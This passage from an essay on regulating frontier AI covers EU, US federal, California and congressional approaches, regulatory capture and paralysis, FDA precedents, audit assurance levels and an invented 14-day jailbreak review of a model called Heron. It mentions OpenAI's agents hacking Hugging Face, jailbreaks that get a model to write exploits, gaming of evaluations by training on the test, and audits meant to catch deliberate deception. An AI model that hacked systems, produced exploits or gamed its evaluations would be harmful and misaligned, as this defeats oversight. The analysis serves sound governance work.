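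Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the company's information is not enough to judge compliance. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A single recording of a harmful output could justify an evaluation, but would rarely amount to a substantiated concern by itself.

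The burden of proof shifts at release, much as it does in aviation law. Before release, the developer has to justify its own conclusion that the risk is acceptable. After release, the Commission has to support its concern with evidence, and if that evidence is inconclusive, the model stays on sale while the Commission asks for more.

### Federal testing in the United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials finished the framework in August, but *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in early November that they were still withholding it. Outsiders therefore do not know who would judge the test results, or what would happen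 if they were still inconclusive when the 30 days end.

Thirty days is enough to run a model on a practice network or compare it with older models, but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Unless testers get access earlier, biology evidence will probably have to come from written tests and expert opinion.

OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the request of government officials. FAR.AI was testing one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, by July, so OpenAI and the officials must have agreed on the limits before the framework was finished. The limited release was milder than the export controls that had taken Claude Fable 5 offline in June, and OpenAI could widen access later.

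Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that releases a model without asking breaks no licensing law. But a company considering whether to refuse a request knows that the same government has used export controls against a competitor, and that threat makes "voluntary" a poor description of its choice.

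This arrangement is in one respect worse for developers than an ordinary licence, because a developer that receives an informal request may not be able to read the criteria, get a written decision or appeal, as licence applicants usually can. The public is also worse off, because outsiders cannot check whether officials let a dangerous model through or held back a harmless one.

### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes company policies partly enforceable. It applies most heavily to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As METR quotes the law, these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law lets developers choose the thresholds.

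When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can also be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as doing so.

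A red-team demonstration could help prove such a case by showing that a safeguard the developer had described did not exist or did not work as claimed. Precise promises are therefore riskier than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company could be sued over a single universal jailbreak if it had promised to stop them all, but probably not if it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

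Under SB 53, developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of an incident mostly covers actual harm, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model. A jailbreak found by testers that hurt nobody would usually not qualify, so the law does not create the early-warning duty that US product-safety law places on manufacturers. It also gives the state no power to block a model. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can still release the model if it follows its framework and describes the evidence honestly.

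### Three bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how the regulator would get its evidence and who would lose if the evidence were inconclusive.

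| Proposal | Main evidence or control | Likely result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Release, unless the regulator can show that the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | No release until the regulator is satisfied |
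| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | More testing, with evaluators who already have access |

The last column is an inference from how each proposal would work. The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, while the FRONTIER Act would probably leave it with the regulator. Without binding standards, the regulator would also have to justify its risk limit, and the developer could reply that nobody had told it the limit beforehand.

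Requiring approval before release protects better against a model whose first failure could be a catastrophe. It is also the easiest system to turn into a general ban, since a regulator could keep asking for one more test. The MONITOR Act's effect would therefore depend heavily on what counts as enough evidence for approval.

Evaluators inside a company could see failed tests and early warnings that a published report would never include. They could also ask for a missing comparison, such as the same task given to an older model, while there was still time to run it. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A court would then judge harm that had already happened and would not have to predict it from a red-team result.

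The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require evidence about the pace of progress across models. The dispute between METR and Anthropic shows how hard that pace is to judge. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model with the hacking skills of today's best before those measures began.

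## Regulators between capture and paralysis

A regulator that can block AI models may come to serve the companies it oversees, which political scientists call capture. It may also fall into paralysis, where it cannot decide or blocks every model by default because that feels safe.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's view that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI.

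An official who can't decide may let a dangerous model through or keep a harmless one off the market, depending on who has the burden of proof.

### How capture could happen

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. An evaluator that publishes a damaging result may not get early access to the next model, and that risk can affect what evaluators write even if nobody threatens them.

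Money creates a similar dependence. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. An investigator who needs such a gift can investigate only companies willing to give it, though the gift is not evidence that METR softened its findings. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls contracted evaluators "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for independent ones, so many evaluations that developers describe as third-party would not qualify.

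Few people have the skills to test frontier models, and many of the organizations that might employ them are developers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. This could help a lot, since *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. The arrangement also brings evaluators closer to the people they are judging. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings have already arisen.

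Regulators can also come to depend on standards that companies write. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) predicts that overly vague AI rules will lead to deference to industry standards. Both recent proposals for grading jailbreaks came from industry, and OpenAI has published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). These documents may well be better than anything a new agency could write in its first year, but a regulator that adopted Anthropic's scale would also adopt its post-AI baseline.

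A company can also demand a kind of proof that no study could produce in time. An official who agreed to wait for a laboratory trial as slow as Active Site's would never be able to act on a model while it was still current.

Some evidence suggests that developers can ignore outside findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk (86 percent), the company had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response. Governments took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings in some form, but only one led to binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, so 86 percent probably overstates how often they did nothing, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

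Groups other than developers could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, all of whom might try to sway a central regulator. They could cite a jailbreak to justify blocking a model they opposed for other reasons.

### How paralysis could happen

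A rule that blocked release over any jailbreak would stop nearly every model, so a regulator would probably enforce it only sometimes.

Asking for more tests has a similar effect. Suppose a harmless model has a 10 percent chance of failing each test by accident, and the tests are independent. Over ten tests, it has a 65 percent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9^10). An official who blocks after any failure and keeps adding tests will eventually block almost every model.

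Officials also have personal reasons to block. If a model they approved helps someone attack a hospital, newspapers can name the hospital and the official, but if they block a model that would have helped the hospital fix its software, probably nobody will make the connection. In the earlier example, a false release was 24 times as bad as a false block, so the threshold for blocking was 4 percent. If an official feels only a tenth of the harm from a false block but all of the harm from a false release, the threshold falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 24), or about 0.4 percent. The official would then block Heron before anyone had tested it, because its starting probability of being dangerous was 2 percent.

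### Evidence from rivals and investors

Amazon, whose report led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, was both a competitor of Anthropic and an investor in it. It also hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud service, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive was among several technology leaders who raised concerns with officials that week.

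A rival developer's bias doesn't change whether an exploit works, but it can affect which results the regulator sees. The rival might try a hundred tasks and report only the two that went badly, or report a weakness that its own model shares. Officials should therefore ask for the complete logs, including failed attempts, and run the same prompts on the rival's model.

An investor in an AI developer has an incentive to play down flaws in the developer's models, so a warning from an investor deserves attention, but silence is little evidence that a model is safe. Regulators would be mistaken to refuse all evidence from companies with a stake in the decision, because those companies employ many of the people who can find serious flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which gives each a reason to treat the other fairly.

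### Enforcement against one company

A rule that every model breaks lets officials choose whom to punish. If any jailbreak legally justifies a block, an official can block a company that has annoyed the government and leave its competitors alone, and each decision will look lawful on its own. Senator Warner suspected this kind of selective enforcement in the Fable 5 order.

A regulator is sometimes right to treat two models differently, for example if tests confirm that the same bypass exposes more dangerous abilities in one than in the other. Outsiders can tell a good reason from a pretext only if they know how other models did on the same test and what the regulator did about those models.

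Even fair officials can penalize careful companies if they count reported jailbreaks. A developer that invites many testers and publishes their findings will have a longer public list of jailbreaks than one that ignores the reports it receives.

### Drug regulators' errors in both directions

US drug regulators have been both too strict and too lenient. A standard trial design allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used national data on the harm done by different diseases to calculate the best figure for each. It was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which they class among terminal illnesses with no existing therapies, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual rule was about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and nearly twice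 too lenient for prostate cancer.

Deadlines have also affected drug safety. A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies and hire more reviewers, but the agency risked losing the money if it missed its review deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) found that approvals then piled up just before the deadlines. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month limit, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth.

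Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 3.27 times the odds of getting a new black-box safety warning. They suggest that agencies rush because everyone can see a missed deadline, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and takes years to appear.

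The study adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but drugs that take until the deadline may still be harder cases. The FDA disputed an earlier version of the finding. CTV News reported that the agency's figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, though the difference was not statistically significant. It also reported that the researchers rechecked their work and stood by it. Faster review also helped patients. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

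The lesson about incentives should apply to AI, but the numbers do not. Nobody has data on harm from AI misuse comparable to national data on disease, so nobody can yet calculate the best threshold for a hacking model. An AI regulator would also learn about its false releases more slowly than the FDA does, because doctors can report a drug's side effects but criminals will not report which model helped them. Deadlines pushed the FDA towards approval, whereas an AI official who fears blame might block a release when the deadline arrives.

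### Remedies and their costs

Several procedures could make both failures less likely. Companies or governments have already tried some of them on AI models.

| Remedy | Tried on AI models? |
|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Yes, mostly by companies for themselves |
| A standard set of comparison models | Only case by case, as in the tests after Fable's withdrawal |
| Independent replication within days | No fixed deadline exists |
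| Holds that lapse without written reasons | Proposed only |
| Responses graded by severity and reversibility | Partly, through staged releases and draft severity scales |
| Publicly funded testers | Yes, in Britain and the United States |
| Independent audits with access to non-public information | Yes, at a basic level |
| Fast appeal to an independent expert | Proposed only |

Fixing thresholds in advance makes selective enforcement harder, and the drug results support setting a different threshold for each kind of decision. Even then, the test behind a threshold may measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Developers could also train a model on the test, or stop just short of the limit. Keeping the tasks secret and replacing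 them regularly would help, but would make it harder for companies to check the regulator's work.

A standard set of comparison models would let an official find out within days whether a failure is unusual. The regulator would need lasting access to the models, including older ones that companies want to retire. Developers would lobby to include a dangerous model with poor safeguards, to make their own models look ordinary. They would also want the regulator to add every new release, which would bring back the gradual rise in accepted risk. Fixing the set for a year and keeping at least one older model in it would limit both problems.

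**Independent replication within days** protects developers from exaggerated reports and people who report flaws from a developer's denials. It requires staff who can start at once and enough computing power to repeat long attacks, and it is realistic mainly for software exploits. Developers should have to preserve the version of the model described in the report, because they could otherwise quietly patch it before the testers arrive and then say that the report was wrong.

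**Time-limited holds** prevent paralysis because they lapse unless the official gives written reasons for renewing them. This gives a developer an incentive to delay access until time runs out, so the clock should stop while the testers are waiting for something from the developer. An official could also renew every hold with the same paragraph, so the reasons should name the missing test, the date it will finish and the result that would end the hold. The FDA's experience suggests that many decisions would still come in the last few days before the deadline, and that someone should check whether those decisions turn out worse.

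Graded responses give an official who is worried but unsure options besides blocking or approving a release. For a hosted model, the official could require a fix or limit access to vetted users. But more options also mean more to argue about, and companies will describe flaws as minor and easy to fix. Officials could also abuse these options, for example by keeping friendly companies on the vetted list and excluding their competitors.

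Publicly funded testers do not need a developer's money. Britain has funded such testers since 2023, and its AI Security Institute describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. But the institute still depends on developers for early access to models, and politics can easily interfere with that access, as it did when the Trump administration asked American companies to withhold their models. Governments also have trouble hiring and keeping people who can do this testing.

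One alternative is to collect money from developers and have someone else choose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would break the link between a company and its tester. The industry as a whole could still press for lower fees or easier terms, as drug companies and patient groups did when they agreed to fees in exchange for deadlines.

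Appeals let a developer get mistakes corrected, such as an unfair comparison, but they take time, and large companies can afford more lawyers than small ones. Every developer would appeal if doing so suspended the hold on a release, so the hold should stay in force while an independent expert decides within a few days. The person who reported the flaw should also be able to appeal. Otherwise, only decisions to block a release would face a challenge.

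### Independent audits

An audit can cover things that no test of a finished model reveals, such as whether managers overruled the safety team. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions. The dates are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and the later ones assume large investments.

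| Level | Length | Access | What it can detect | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model with safeguards on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | Training and test logs, safety cases and staff interviews | Selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 |
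| AAL-3 | Years | All models, relevant staff and major decisions as they happen | More subtle errors, and some deliberate deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Any significant deception | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they cannot see. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. Even an AAL-1 audit usually takes weeks, so a regulator facing a sudden jailbreak report could use an existing audit but could rarely get a new one in time.

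Audits are spreading quickly. Illinois will require large developers to have one every year from 2028, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* shows that the audit will cover compliance with the law, not whether a model is safe to release. California will certify verification organisations by 2028 but does not require developers to use them. In an agreement with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX said they would each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract, without completing an audit.

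The usual weakness of audits is that the audited company pays for them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite the 737 MAX, for which Boeing did too much of its own certification. Companies can also shop around for a favorable audit. If each honest auditor has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious problem, a company that secretly hires five and publishes only the best report has a 67 percent chance of getting a clean one (1 − 0.8^5). A public register of every audit a company commissions would expose this practice.

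Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and observe waiting periods when they move to or from industry. They would also create a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter entry rules.

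An audit can also give a company more protection than it deserves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a company might cite a three-week audit in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the model version and use that the evaluators examined, and would require a new review when the developer updates the model. That would make an old certificate less useful as a defense, but it would require more auditors than now exist.

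### Fourteen days with one report

In this invented example, Heron's developer plans to put the model on sale to everyone in three days. Vetted security teams are already using it. The regulator has published a rule based on a secret set of 120 hacking tasks. The rule limits a model to vetted users if the 95 percent confidence interval for the jailbroken model's lead over the best comparison model is entirely above 10 percentage points. The limit ends when the interval is entirely below 10 points. If the interval includes 10 points, the official may extend a hold once, for a week, to run a named test.

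On day 0, the company behind Kestrel reports a jailbreak that gets Heron, a competing model, to write working exploits. It declares its commercial interest and hands over its logs, including those of failed attempts. The regulator sends the report to Heron's developer, which must preserve the model's current version.

**Day 1.** An official puts a seven-day hold on the public launch and names two tests in the written reasons: whether other people can repeat the jailbreak, and how Heron compares with existing models. The security teams keep their access.

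On days 2 to 4, publicly funded testers repeat the attack, and it works in 31 of 50 attempts. They also give a short description of it to five ordinary programmers, three of whom succeed within a day. Heron's developer replies that weaker models can do the same.

On days 5 and 6, the testers give the 120 tasks to Heron and the comparison models, with the same hints and budget. Jailbroken Heron solves 66, and the best comparison model, which is open-weight, solves 36. The gap is 25 percentage points, with an interval from about 13 to 37, so the developer's reply is wrong for these tasks. The same jailbreak works on Kestrel, but Kestrel solves only 33.

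On day 7, the official limits Heron to vetted users and publishes the reasons. Kestrel stays on sale because it does no better than the open-weight model, but its developer has to fix the flaw.

**Days 8 and 9.** Heron's developer appeals, and an independent expert finds that a technical fault cut short some of the comparison model's attempts. The testers repeat those attempts, and the comparison model's score rises to 37. The bottom of the interval is now about 12 points, so the decision stands.

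**Day 10.** The developer submits a new classifier.

On days 11 to 13, the testers attack the repaired version with variations on the original jailbreak, using 120 new tasks in case the developer trained on the old ones. Heron solves 30 and the comparison model 38. The interval for the difference in solve rates runs from about −18 to 5 points. The testers also send 300 ordinary programming requests, and the new classifier blocks nine, compared with four before.

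On **day 14**, the official lifts the limit and Heron goes on sale. The regulator publishes the number of attempts, the budgets and every model's results, including Kestrel's, but keeps the jailbreak secret.

The public launch was 11 days late, and the security teams lost nothing. If the company had planned to publish Heron's weights, the official could not have limited access to vetted users on day 7 and would have had to stop publication. If the report had concerned a pathogen, the testers could have confirmed the jailbreak by day 4, but the comparison on day 6 would have covered only written answers.
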